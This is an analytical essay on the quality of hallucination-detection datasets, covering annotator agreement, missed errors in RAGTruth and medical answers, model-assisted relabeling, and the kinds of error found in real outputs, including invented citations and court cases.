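Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, flags a sentence as a hallucination, and two others, who are right 60% of the time, do not. A majority vote would pass the sentence. If hallucinated and sound sentences are equally common, the odds that it is a hallucination are

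(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

so the model gives an 80% probability that the lone annotator is right.

The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If most of them misunderstand the same rule, the model will give them high reliability scores and give a low score to anyone who understood it. A builder should therefore read some of a low-scoring annotator's labels before removing that person.

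Three annotators labeled each remaining item in TRIVIA+, and the majority decided the final label. If each annotator were right 77% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. Removing the weakest annotators should have raised that figure, but any tendency to make the same mistakes would have lowered it.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement can be high even when annotators have no skill. If two people each flag 2% of answers at random, they will agree on 96% of them, because both pass nearly everything. Kappa corrects for this:

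κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more annotators by using the share of annotator pairs who agree on each answer. With three annotators, an answer scores 1 if they all give it the same label and 1/3 if they split two to one.

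Ren and colleagues had all three annotators label the first 200 AuthenHallu dialogues, which contain 400 answers, and report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591. If annotators flagged answers by chance at the dataset's overall hallucination rate of 31.4%, two of them would both flag an answer or both pass it with probability

*P*ₑ = 0.314² + 0.686² = 0.569

The observed agreement was therefore about

*P*ₒ = 0.569 + 0.591 × (1 − 0.569) = 0.82

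Pairs of annotators gave the same label to about 82% of answers, but they agreed less often about which answers were hallucinations. Ren and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.738 between pairs, so when one annotator flagged an answer, another also flagged it roughly 74% of the time.

Pairs of annotators agreed on 82% of the answers, so the three must have split on about a quarter of them, or roughly 100 of 400. The lead annotator decided those cases. A single annotator labeled the other 200 dialogues. At the same level of agreement, a second annotator would have labeled about 70 of the 400 answers in those dialogues differently, but nobody knows which ones.

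The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.8 for RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement on answers. AuthenHallu's annotators had a harder job because they had to check conversations on any topic against general world knowledge, while RAGTruth's annotators had the source shown alongside the answer. TRIVIA+ reports 0.46 for items with three votes.

Comparisons like this are approximate because kappa also depends on the base rate. Annotators who agree on 90% of answers have a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers contain an error, but only 0.44 if a tenth do. Enriching a sample with errors can therefore raise kappa without any improvement in the annotators' work. Builders should publish the raw agreement and the base rate along with kappa.

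High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two annotators can overlook the same error. Re-annotations of RAGTruth found many errors that the original annotators had missed.

### Mistakes and real ambiguity

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something, and sometimes because the text or the rules allow two readings. A majority vote is a reasonable way to correct oversights. But if an answer is ambiguous, the vote produces a label that looks as certain as any other.

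In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues had annotators work alone first, then discuss their disagreements, but encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, could be as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion, it was 0.68 for separating unwanted hallucinations from consistent or benign text, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category.

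Much of the original disagreement was evidently oversight, since it disappeared once the annotators discussed their labels. Some of the rest looks like real ambiguity, because it persisted after discussion and grew when they had to separate out the questionable cases. But agreement after discussion is not independent, as some annotators may have deferred to a confident colleague. It doesn't show how well a new group would reproduce the labels.

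*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024), which describes Mu-SHROOM's predecessor SHROOM, reports something similar. Five annotators judged whether each output followed from a reference text. They often disagreed, whereas they would nearly always have been unanimous if the question had been clear-cut. All five rarely agreed that a paraphrase was a hallucination, but they agreed much more often that a translation or dictionary definition was. Carelessness alone would not explain this difference between tasks, and whether a loose paraphrase still means the same thing is partly a matter of opinion.

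Mu-SHROOM records the spans each annotator marked, including those that only one person marked. The researchers wrote a question for each of 200 Wikipedia pages, had models answer without seeing the page, and picked fluent, relevant answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. In the Chinese part, up to six people labeled each answer. Every stretch of text has a "soft" label, the share of annotators who marked it, and a "hard" label, which shows whether more than half did. Developers can compare a detector's output with either label.

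Soft labels preserve the disagreement between annotators but not the reasons for it. If two out of five annotators marked a phrase, they may have caught a clear error that the other three missed, or they may have read an ambiguous phrase differently. Some of the disagreement in Mu-SHROOM is plainly noise. Liu and colleagues found that the hard label covers only the first two characters of a three-character Chinese word for "producer", and that annotators marked percent signs in some places but not in others.

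Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by having people correct the answers instead of marking them. Forty participants rewrote 150 answers from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, with four people working separately on each answer. Software recorded what they deleted. On average, all four people deleted the same 157 tokens per answer, while Mu-SHROOM's annotators had all marked the same 30. Pairwise agreement on individual tokens was 0.756, compared with 0.462 for the original spans.

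The comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting. The participants had better search tools than Mu-SHROOM's annotators, and four people reach unanimity more easily than six. The 0.462 figure is also suspiciously low. Six annotators who split evenly on every token would still score 0.4, so the calculation may have left out text that nobody marked.

Rewriting also removes true statements. One answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that the film won the Palme d'Or. A participant corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true and needed deleting only because the answer was now about another film. Counting every deletion as a hallucination therefore overstates the number of errors. Rewriting is still a good way to make annotators read closely, if someone checks the deletions afterward.

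A builder can separate oversights from ambiguity by showing each disputed span to the annotators who didn't mark it and asking whether they missed it or disagree. Spans on which they still disagree can keep a split label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes a series of competitions, *Learning with Disagreements*, that uses such labels in two ways. A system can predict how a group's judgments will divide or what each annotator will decide. Both tasks require the individual votes, which are lost if a dataset contains only the majority's decision.

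## Finding the errors that annotators miss

In a dataset of natural errors, an unmarked answer may still contain a mistake that annotators missed. Missed errors make a model look more accurate than it is. They also distort tests of detectors, because a detector that correctly flags a missed error is scored as raising a false alarm.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers contain an error, but the annotators noticed only 300 of them. A detector flags 240 of those 300, 120 of the 200 that the annotators missed, and 40 answers with no error. Measured against the annotators' labels, its recall is 240 / 300 = 80% and its precision is 240 / 400 = 60%. Measured against complete labels, its recall would be 360 / 500 = 72% and its precision 360 / 400 = 90%. The incomplete labels understate the detector's precision because they count 120 real errors as false positives.

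### Reading RAGTruth a second time

According to Yu and colleagues, two annotators independently reviewed every answer in RAGTruth, but they still seem to have missed many errors. For *ragtruth-plus-plus* (RAGTruth++), Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of the dataset's question-answering and summarization outputs, which raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

The original annotators may have overlooked errors, but the new ones may also have applied a stricter standard or split the same errors into smaller spans. Splitting can't explain most of the rise, because more than 200 answers that had no marked error now have at least one. We can work this out from Yu and colleagues' test of SelfCheckGPT on the new labels, which found a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 14.3%. With only 408 answers, those figures are possible only if 43 of 51 flags were correct, so the new labels mark about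 43 / 0.143, or 300, answers as hallucinated. The original labels marked at most 86, since they contained only 86 spans.

A stricter standard is harder to rule out. The written rules left little room for one, since Niu and colleagues already counted subtle additions and details that were true but unsupported. But annotators who follow the same rules can still differ in how strictly they apply them. Blue Guardrails also has a commercial interest in showing that errors go unnoticed, because it sells a detector. In Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, that detector judged 94.4% of answers correctly on the company's own pharmaceutical benchmark, compared with 53.6% to 62.3% for six other tools.

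The tenfold rise probably wouldn't hold for RAGTruth as a whole, because the 408 answers started with an average of 0.21 marked spans, about half the average of 0.43 for these two tasks across the full dataset.

### A model as auditor

Yu and colleagues re-annotated all 2,675 answers in the test split and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first labeled every answer, and its label differed from the original in 1,546 cases (58%). Two of the researchers reviewed each of those cases independently and settled their differences by discussion. They kept the original labels for the other 1,129 answers after checking a random 70 and finding more than 98% of those labels correct.

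The new labels have 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans as the old ones. The reviewers marked at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. If the reviewers removed every error label from only a few answers, the number of answers with a marked error rose from about 990 to 1,670, or from 37% to 62% of the total.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by type:

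| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 38.6% | The article calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria; the answer calls it a "common route" |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | A fraternity would have to establish damages; the answer asserts that it cannot show financial harm |
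| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 10.3% | |

The miscounted passengers are an error under any reading of the rules, and a quarter of the added spans are errors of that type. More than half of the added spans are generalizations or inferences, on which careful readers disagree. So the rise in RAGTruth-Enhance includes many clear errors that the original annotators missed, but a stricter standard could account for a good part of the rise.

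The check of 70 answers is weak evidence for leaving 1,129 unreviewed. More than 98% of the 70 were correct, which means at most one mistake, but one mistake in 70 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 7.7%, or 87 of the unreviewed answers. Yu and colleagues also give 1,546 as both the number of answers the model flagged and the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers never rejected a flag. The paper may contain a mistake, but the reviewers could also have deferred to the model.

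### Detectors on the new labels

Yu and colleagues scored their detector, RT4CHART, on both sets of new labels. It uses GPT-4o mini to check each claim against short chunks of the source and then against the whole source. They compared it with several other detectors, including the span detector LettuceDetect and a commercial tool from Vectara. LettuceDetect's developers trained and tested it on RAGTruth's original labels (*LettuceDetect*, 2025).

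| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall, RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |

A detector that flagged exactly the answers that the original annotators marked would have perfect recall on the original labels. On the new labels, its recall would be at most 86 / 300 = 29% on RAGTruth++ and 1 / 1.68 = 60% on RAGTruth-Enhance. LettuceDetect and Vectara have recall close to both figures, as we would expect if they mostly catch the errors that the original annotators caught. LettuceDetect may have learned in training to miss the same errors as those annotators. The missed errors may also be harder to detect.

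The Claude judge's 21% false-positive rate on RAGTruth rests on the original labels too, so some of those false alarms were probably real errors.

RT4CHART's lead doesn't depend on its makers' own labels. Its F1 is 12 points above the best competitor's on RAGTruth-Enhance, which its makers labeled, and 35 points above on RAGTruth++, which someone else labeled. But most answers in both datasets contain an error, so flagging all 408 answers in RAGTruth++ would give an F1 of about 85%, higher than RT4CHART's 77.6%. On RAGTruth-Enhance, flagging every answer would give about 77%, lower than RT4CHART's 84.5%.

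RT4CHART's recall is higher on the labels its makers produced. On RAGTruth-Enhance it is 89% for question answering and 83% for summarization, but only 72% on RAGTruth++, which covers the same two tasks. Blue Guardrails may have marked more errors, or the auditing model may tend to detect the same errors as RT4CHART. RAGTruth-Enhance covers the split that the 408 answers in RAGTruth++ came from, so comparing the two sets of labels directly would help explain the difference.

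### How much a first reading misses in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured what annotators miss on a first reading of 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They split the answers into sections at line breaks. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers then marked the sections where they found an error. Most answers had at least two annotators, and some had eight.

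Several annotators read each of 1,741 sections and agreed that it contained a claim. They unanimously found an error in six of these sections. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same answers, and Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators.

| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| The annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 had flagged it | 389 |
| The prompt was meant to induce an error, but nobody flagged one | 35 |
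| The annotators had flagged it, but GPT-5 hadn't | 8 |

Medical experts judged each section on their own, then revised their verdicts after reading the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Separately, fact-checkers looked for published evidence for or against each section. The experts found an error in about 84% of the sections and the fact-checkers in about 75%.

| Labels treated as correct | Who flagged errors | Precision | Recall |
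|---|---|---|---|
| First reading plus medical experts | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
| First reading plus medical experts | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| First reading plus fact-checkers | One annotator | 75% | 20% |
| First reading plus fact-checkers | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| First reading, unanimous sections only | GPT-5 | 2% | 83% |

A single annotator caught about a fifth of the errors. When scored against the unanimous first-reading labels, 98 in every 100 of GPT-5's flags counted as false alarms, but after adjudication nine in ten turned out to be right.

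GPT-5's measured recall is probably too high, because an error that neither it nor any annotator flagged never reached the adjudicators. Cecil and Freedman also tried new runs of GPT-5 and Gemini, whose flags had not gone to adjudication. The new runs had lower precision and recall but still caught far more errors than a single annotator.

Some of the errors that the annotators missed were outside their task. Their instructions excluded checking references and didn't ask about missing information, but the adjudicators counted some problems of both kinds as errors. Some experts also saw no error at first but changed their minds because of the comments. Even so, 35% of the experts' verdicts were "major error" before they had read any comments, so many of the missed errors were serious, and experts recognized them without being influenced by the comments.

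Adjudication didn't produce agreement, either. Experts and fact-checkers reached the same verdict 73% of the time. Both groups flagged most sections, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

Annotators miss even more errors when they rate an answer as a whole. They also scored each answer's overall accuracy, and most of the longer answers with a perfect average score contained at least one section with an error.

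Cecil and Freedman then tried their method on *MedExpert*, an older dataset in which a single expert had labeled most answers. GPT-5 flagged sections that the original annotators had not marked as wrong, and medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the flagged sections they reviewed. Some errors were minor and arguably outside the dataset's intended scope, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

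### When a model supplies the labels

A model can easily find candidate errors, but letting it decide the labels too is risky. In the TRIVIA+ experiments in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a language model's labels matched the human labels for 74.9% of the answers. The table gives F1, in percent, for the same detectors scored against each set of labels.

| Detector | Human labels | Model's labels |
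|---|---|---|
| Claude judge with examples | 69.2 | 92.9 |
| Claude judge, improved prompt | 67.0 | 91.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 66.3 | 70.8 |

The labels evidently came from the plain Claude judge, since both are 74.9% accurate and the paper leaves the judge's score on these labels blank. The first two detectors are the same judge with a different prompt. They repeat most of the mistakes in the labels and are scored as correct when they do, so the 92.9% mainly reflects how consistent the judge is across prompts.

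Human mistakes didn't inflate the judge's score in this way. The researchers also corrupted 15% of the human labels. The judge with examples scored 68.2% when they substituted the labels of annotators whom the majority had overruled, 63.6% when they substituted overruled labels at random, and 61.3% when they flipped labels at random.

Training on bad labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's score by two or three points. The paper is inconsistent about whether the kind of noise matters. Its introduction describes noise that depends on the item, as opposed to random noise, as a significant hindrance. Its results section reports no significant difference, and the published abstract mentions only label noise in general. The numbers support the results section, with F1 between 63.2% and 64.3% for the item-dependent kinds of noise and 63.1% for random flips.

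Model-made labels are nevertheless common. *CORTEX* (2026) tests a detector on RAGTruth's original human spans and on HalluRAG, whose sentences GPT-4o labeled. For *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B marked spans in answers from three models that RAGTruth doesn't cover. The researchers checked samples of ten answers and found that Qwen mostly erred by flagging sound text, while clear misses were rare. Human annotators tend to miss errors instead, which is a good reason to combine human and model labels. But a checker has to search the unmarked text to find misses, so a quick check like this probably understates them.

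### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two annotators who work independently provide a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 36, and 24 are the same. The second annotator found 24 of the first one's 40 errors, or 60%. If that annotator finds 60% of all errors, then 36 is 60% of the total:

total = (40 × 36) / 24 = 60

Together they found 40 + 36 − 24 = 52 different errors, so about 8 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With counts this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 52 to about 68.

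The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Here is a made-up set of 80 errors that produces exactly the same counts:

| | Errors | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 32 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 1 |
| Subtle | 48 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 28 |

The annotators have missed 28 errors, not 8. Most of the errors they both found are obvious, and this large overlap makes both annotators look more thorough than they are. Estimating each row separately gives the correct totals, (28 × 24) / 21 = 32 and (12 × 12) / 3 = 48, but a builder would have to sort the errors by difficulty first. Errors too subtle for either annotator to ever notice don't affect the counts, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

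The estimate can also be too high. If one annotator marks correct text by mistake, the other is unlikely to mark the same words, so their marks overlap less and the estimate rises. The builder should therefore remove rejected marks before calculating it.

### A procedure with several passes

The following procedure uses people and models to find candidates, but leaves the decisions to people.

1. Have two annotators mark each answer independently, without seeing any model's suggestions. Keep both sets of marks.
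2. Ask judge models from at least two companies to list possible errors and quote the relevant evidence. Don't use a detector that you plan to test, or a close relative of one.
3. Pool all the candidates and hide who proposed them. Add some sound statements that nobody flagged. If the adjudicators confirm many of those, they are deferring to the list.
4. Have adjudicators with the right expertise judge each candidate before they read any comments, then again afterward. Record both verdicts.
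5. For each new error, record whether the first annotators overlooked it, whether the rules have changed, or whether it is part of an older span. Anyone who compares the old and new totals will need this.
6. Draw a random sample of the answers that nobody flagged and have new annotators read them closely. If 300 answers contain no errors, the true rate among the unflagged answers is probably below 1%. If errors do turn up, add them to the estimated error rate with the appropriate weights, and consider another pass.
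7. Publish the labels from every pass along with the final ones, so that others can see how a detector's score changes as the labels become more complete.

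## What kinds of error real outputs contain

RAGTruth and AuthenHallu give the most detailed counts of natural errors by type, but all their answers come from models available in 2023. Models have since improved a great deal, and many now search the web before they answer. Some of the old errors have become rare, others persist in subtler forms, and search has introduced new ones.

### Unsupported additions and contradictions

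For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had six models answer questions from passages, summarize news, and describe a restaurant or bar from a list of fields and customer reviews. The last column below is the average number of marked spans divided by the average answer length.

| Task | Answers | With a marked error | Marked spans | Spans per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 | 0.94 |
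| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 | 0.41 |
| Summarizing older news (CNN and Daily Mail) | 3,768 | 30.9% | 1,474 | 0.32 |
| Summarizing recent news | 1,890 | 27.6% | 598 | 0.36 |

The models added unsupported information more often than they contradicted the source, especially in question answering. In one example, the source mentions that a couple divorced in 1968 and that the woman met the surviving members of a band at a premiere in 2006. The model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere.

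Some contradictions were just as obvious. One listing had "false" under reservations, and the model wrote that the restaurant took reservations. Other contradictions were much subtler. A reviewer complained that a place was always crowded, and the model wrote that the restaurant was "located in a crowded area".

Datasets with injected errors contain many contradictions, because swapping a name or a number usually produces one. They contain fewer additions if the builder only replaces words, because an addition, such as an invented reconciliation, requires a new clause. Datasets in which a model writes the whole false answer can include both.

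Business descriptions have far more errors than the other tasks, partly because models treat empty fields as "no". Niu and colleagues traced 1,642 spans to this error, or 17.7% of all spans in the task. Without them, the task would still have 2.6 times as many spans as question answering. Models also misread opening times and other attributes. The instructions may have led models to pad their descriptions when they ran out of facts, because they asked for 100 to 200 words about a business with only eight listed fields and up to three reviews.

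Models sometimes read an empty field in structured data as a "no" rather than an unknown. Someone who injects errors into a correct description would probably not think of this mistake, because they don't see the empty field.

In every task, the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave far fewer faulty responses than the four open models, but error rates also varied by task. Annotators marked errors in 4.9% of GPT-4's answers to questions and 28.1% of its business descriptions. For Llama-2-13B, a small open model, the figures were 40.3% and 95.2%. These counts use the original labels. Later re-annotations mostly added labels for generalizations and inferences, so the counts understate the subtler errors in particular.

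### Longer answers and later sentences

Longer answers had more marked errors. Summaries of longer sources also had more errors, but source length made little difference in the other two tasks. When Niu and colleagues split the news articles into three equal groups by length, the average number of errors per summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest. They suggest that long news articles are harder to understand, while the sources for the other tasks are more structured.

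Another explanation is that the instructions allowed longer summaries for longer articles. They limited each summary to a quarter of the article's length, up to 200 words, so the limit was at most 92 words for articles in the shortest group and at least 146 for those in the longest. If models wrote close to the limit, the longer summaries had no more errors per word than the shorter ones. An experiment that held summary length constant would show whether this explanation is right.

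Errors in answers and summaries tended to occur near the end, so annotators who tire toward the end of a long answer will miss errors where they are most common. In business descriptions, more errors came in the first half, where models usually listed the attributes. Injected errors don't reproduce these patterns unless the builder places them to match.

### Errors in ordinary conversation

Ren and colleagues' annotators sorted the 251 hallucinated answers in AuthenHallu into three types. They found 157 that conflict with known facts (62.5%), 85 that conflict with the user's request (33.9%), and 9 in which the model contradicts itself (3.6%).

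This definition of hallucination is broader than most. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model instead described what amphetamine is. The annotators labeled the answer a hallucination because it didn't fit the request, although the description may have been accurate and the evasion was arguably the right response. Leaving out all 85 answers of this type would lower the hallucination rate from 31.4% to about 21%, but that would exclude too many, since some of them may also misstate what the user wrote.

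The types also overlap. The muddled algebra about the bat and ball counts as a self-contradiction, because one line doesn't follow from the line before. Another user asked whether an object falling from 100 meters hits the ground with the same energy it gained by being lifted there. The model gave the same formula for both energies and concluded that they differ. The annotators called this an error of fact, but it is also a self-contradiction, so the count of nine self-contradictions is probably too low.

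Some of HaluEval's injected answers reflect a misunderstanding of the question, so injected data can contain the second type of error. A broken chain of reasoning is harder to produce by editing. Changing a number in a correct solution creates one wrong line, whereas a model that makes a mistake usually carries it through the later steps to the end of the solution.

The topics with the highest hallucination rates were as follows.

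| Topic | Hallucination rate | Typical words in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Math and number problems | 60% | solve, equation, prime |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% | today, current, yesterday |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% | diffusion, transformer, token |
| Chatbots and AI tools | 42% | chatgpt, internet, access |
| Nature and simple concepts | 41% | apples, legs, riddle |
| Grammar and correction | 40% | rephrase, rewrite, letters |
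| AI assistants and prompt design | 37% | prompt, assistant, chatbot |
| Medicine and health | 36% | pain, disease, medication |

The rates for individual topics are imprecise because the 400 dialogues cover 24 topics, or about 17 dialogues each. If a topic had 20 answers and 12 were wrong, the 95% interval would run from 36% to 81%. The higher rate in mathematics than in medicine may therefore be due to chance.

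Ren and colleagues attribute the errors about dates to weak reasoning about time. But the typical words suggest that many users asked for today's date, which a model without a clock or a search tool can only guess. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors about AI to difficult quantitative reasoning, but the words suggest that people were asking chatbots about chatbots, some of them too new to appear in the training data.

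Many of these errors should be much rarer now. Current models routinely solve puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and many chatbots receive today's date in their system prompt. AuthenHallu's topic rates largely reflect older models that few people still use, since 63% of its dialogues have answers from Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B or Alpaca-13B, three small open models from early 2023.

### What stronger models get wrong

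A stronger model's remaining errors may also look more like correct text. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested this on RAGTruth's question-answering data. Software linked each sentence in an answer to any passages with a similar meaning, and the answer scored higher if more of its sentences had links.

Hallucinated answers from the Llama-2 models scored lower on average than sound ones, as we would expect if the models had departed from the passages. One Llama answer, for example, mentioned a SIM card that appeared in none of the passages. But GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher than its sound ones. When a user asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys, GPT-4's hallucinated answer followed the wording of the passages so closely that it got a perfect score.

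The result is only suggestive, because GPT-4 rarely made errors. At its overall error rate of 4.4%, about six of the 146 test answers would have contained an error. The score also barely separated good answers from bad ones for the Llama models. If the pattern holds, it would help explain why people overlook errors by better models, since familiar wording makes a false sentence look supported.

Many of the problems in FaithBench's hard cases from 2024 are not clear-cut errors. Unwanted hallucinations appeared in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries. The figures from Bao and colleagues imply that another 13% contained nothing worse than a questionable statement, 13% contained nothing worse than a benign addition, and 34% had no problems. Injected datasets usually lack the questionable and benign cases, because a builder writing an error tries to make it definitely wrong.

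### Invented references in scientific papers

References are the easiest place to look for newer errors on a large scale, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, as follows:

1. Search two large indexes of academic work for each title. This matched 95.1% of references.
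2. Have GPT-4o mini remove entries that aren't academic references and clean up badly extracted titles, then search again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Look for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. Compare the share still unmatched with the share before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and treat the increase as invented references.

The comparison in step 4 is important because real references also go unmatched, for example when a title has a typo. It gives an estimate for each archive but doesn't show which references a model invented.

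| Archive | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after people had started writing with ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI search and research assistants, which supply references automatically, caused it. Search access evidently didn't eliminate invented references. But the rise doesn't show that models became less accurate, because more authors may have started taking references from them.

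The typical affected paper has one or two false references in a long, mostly correct list. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Reviewers often miss these errors. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still there when journals published the papers.

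Other researchers have also found increases:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had an invented reference, and half of those came from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Across all the venues studied, software produced 464 candidates, and a cautious manual check confirmed 30.

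Researchers disagree much more about how common invented references are than about whether they are increasing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' work with a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who also audited PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025, and one of every 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references were invented, which is about one for every seven papers if each paper has about 51 references.

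Differences in method could explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and many invented references probably have neither. Zhao and colleagues count any increase in titles they couldn't find, which could include some real but obscure works.

### References assembled from real works

An audit can also report errors that its own software introduced. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had reported that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be found. İlter's software had extracted the citations from PDF files and garbled many of them. Using the surveys' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the citations that the first version had counted as missing was fabricated.

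Nine of the 13 were "chimeric", meaning that they combined details of real works into a reference to a work that doesn't exist. For example, ContrastiveMix is a real method for searching across languages, by Do, Lee and Hwang, but one survey credited it to Lin, Chen and Liu and gave it a title about understanding speech. Another reference had the correct arXiv number for the Self-Refine paper, but its authors were invented and its title had "with GPT-4" added. A tool that only checks whether the arXiv number leads to a paper would accept this reference.

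Automatic checks were poor at finding these references. In the first pass, the software classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. A later comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. İlter found the others by reading the entries, with help from Claude.

Eleven of the 13 false references came from two surveys, but even the worst survey had only seven among its 336 references, or 2%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that false references are thinly spread. Both results suggest that a minority of papers contain false references and that most of the other references in those papers are fine.

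Datasets with injected errors include false citations, but the altered entries in HALLMARK usually have one fault, whereas chimeric references have several. False citations in real model outputs also have patterns that randomly swapping authors wouldn't reproduce. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference names a real researcher, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

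### False accounts of real court cases

Invented court cases became notorious in 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's database now contains 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

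Judging by the database, the problem may have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

That explanation is plausible, but the decline is uncertain. The four counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. At the end of 2025, the database had only about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So Charlotin has apparently found some 230 older cases since then, and recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, which could easily erase the drop from 435 to 376. Even a real decline might mean that lawyers check more carefully or that judges mention the problem less often.

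The errors that reach court also seem to be getting harder to spot. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Charlotin's database entry for a British immigration case from November 2025 lists one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a court filing did not exist, although the cases were real. The lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

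To find this kind of error, an annotator has to read the decision, not just look it up. HALLMARK doesn't cover these errors because it tests only whether a reference's details are correct, not whether the cited work supports the claim. Datasets that inject errors into document-based answers do include statements that conflict with a source, but their sources are usually far shorter than a court decision.

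Like other incident records, the database shows that these errors occur but not how often.

### Errors that come with search

A model that searches the web can find facts it never learned, but it can also misread what it finds or repeat false claims from a page. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues reported that even specialized legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools have probably changed since.

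A newer error is a link to a real page that doesn't contain the stated fact. Haus Research checked 1,826 citations from the search product Perplexity for claims about 210 technology companies. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures. Citations for questions about who runs a company passed least often, at 44.3%.

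The 34.7% includes both pages that lack the figure and pages that won't open. A missing figure suggests a faithfulness error, but a page that won't open may have since moved or may block automated visitors. The AI Downside also exists to document AI's failures, so it is unlikely to publicize an audit with good results.

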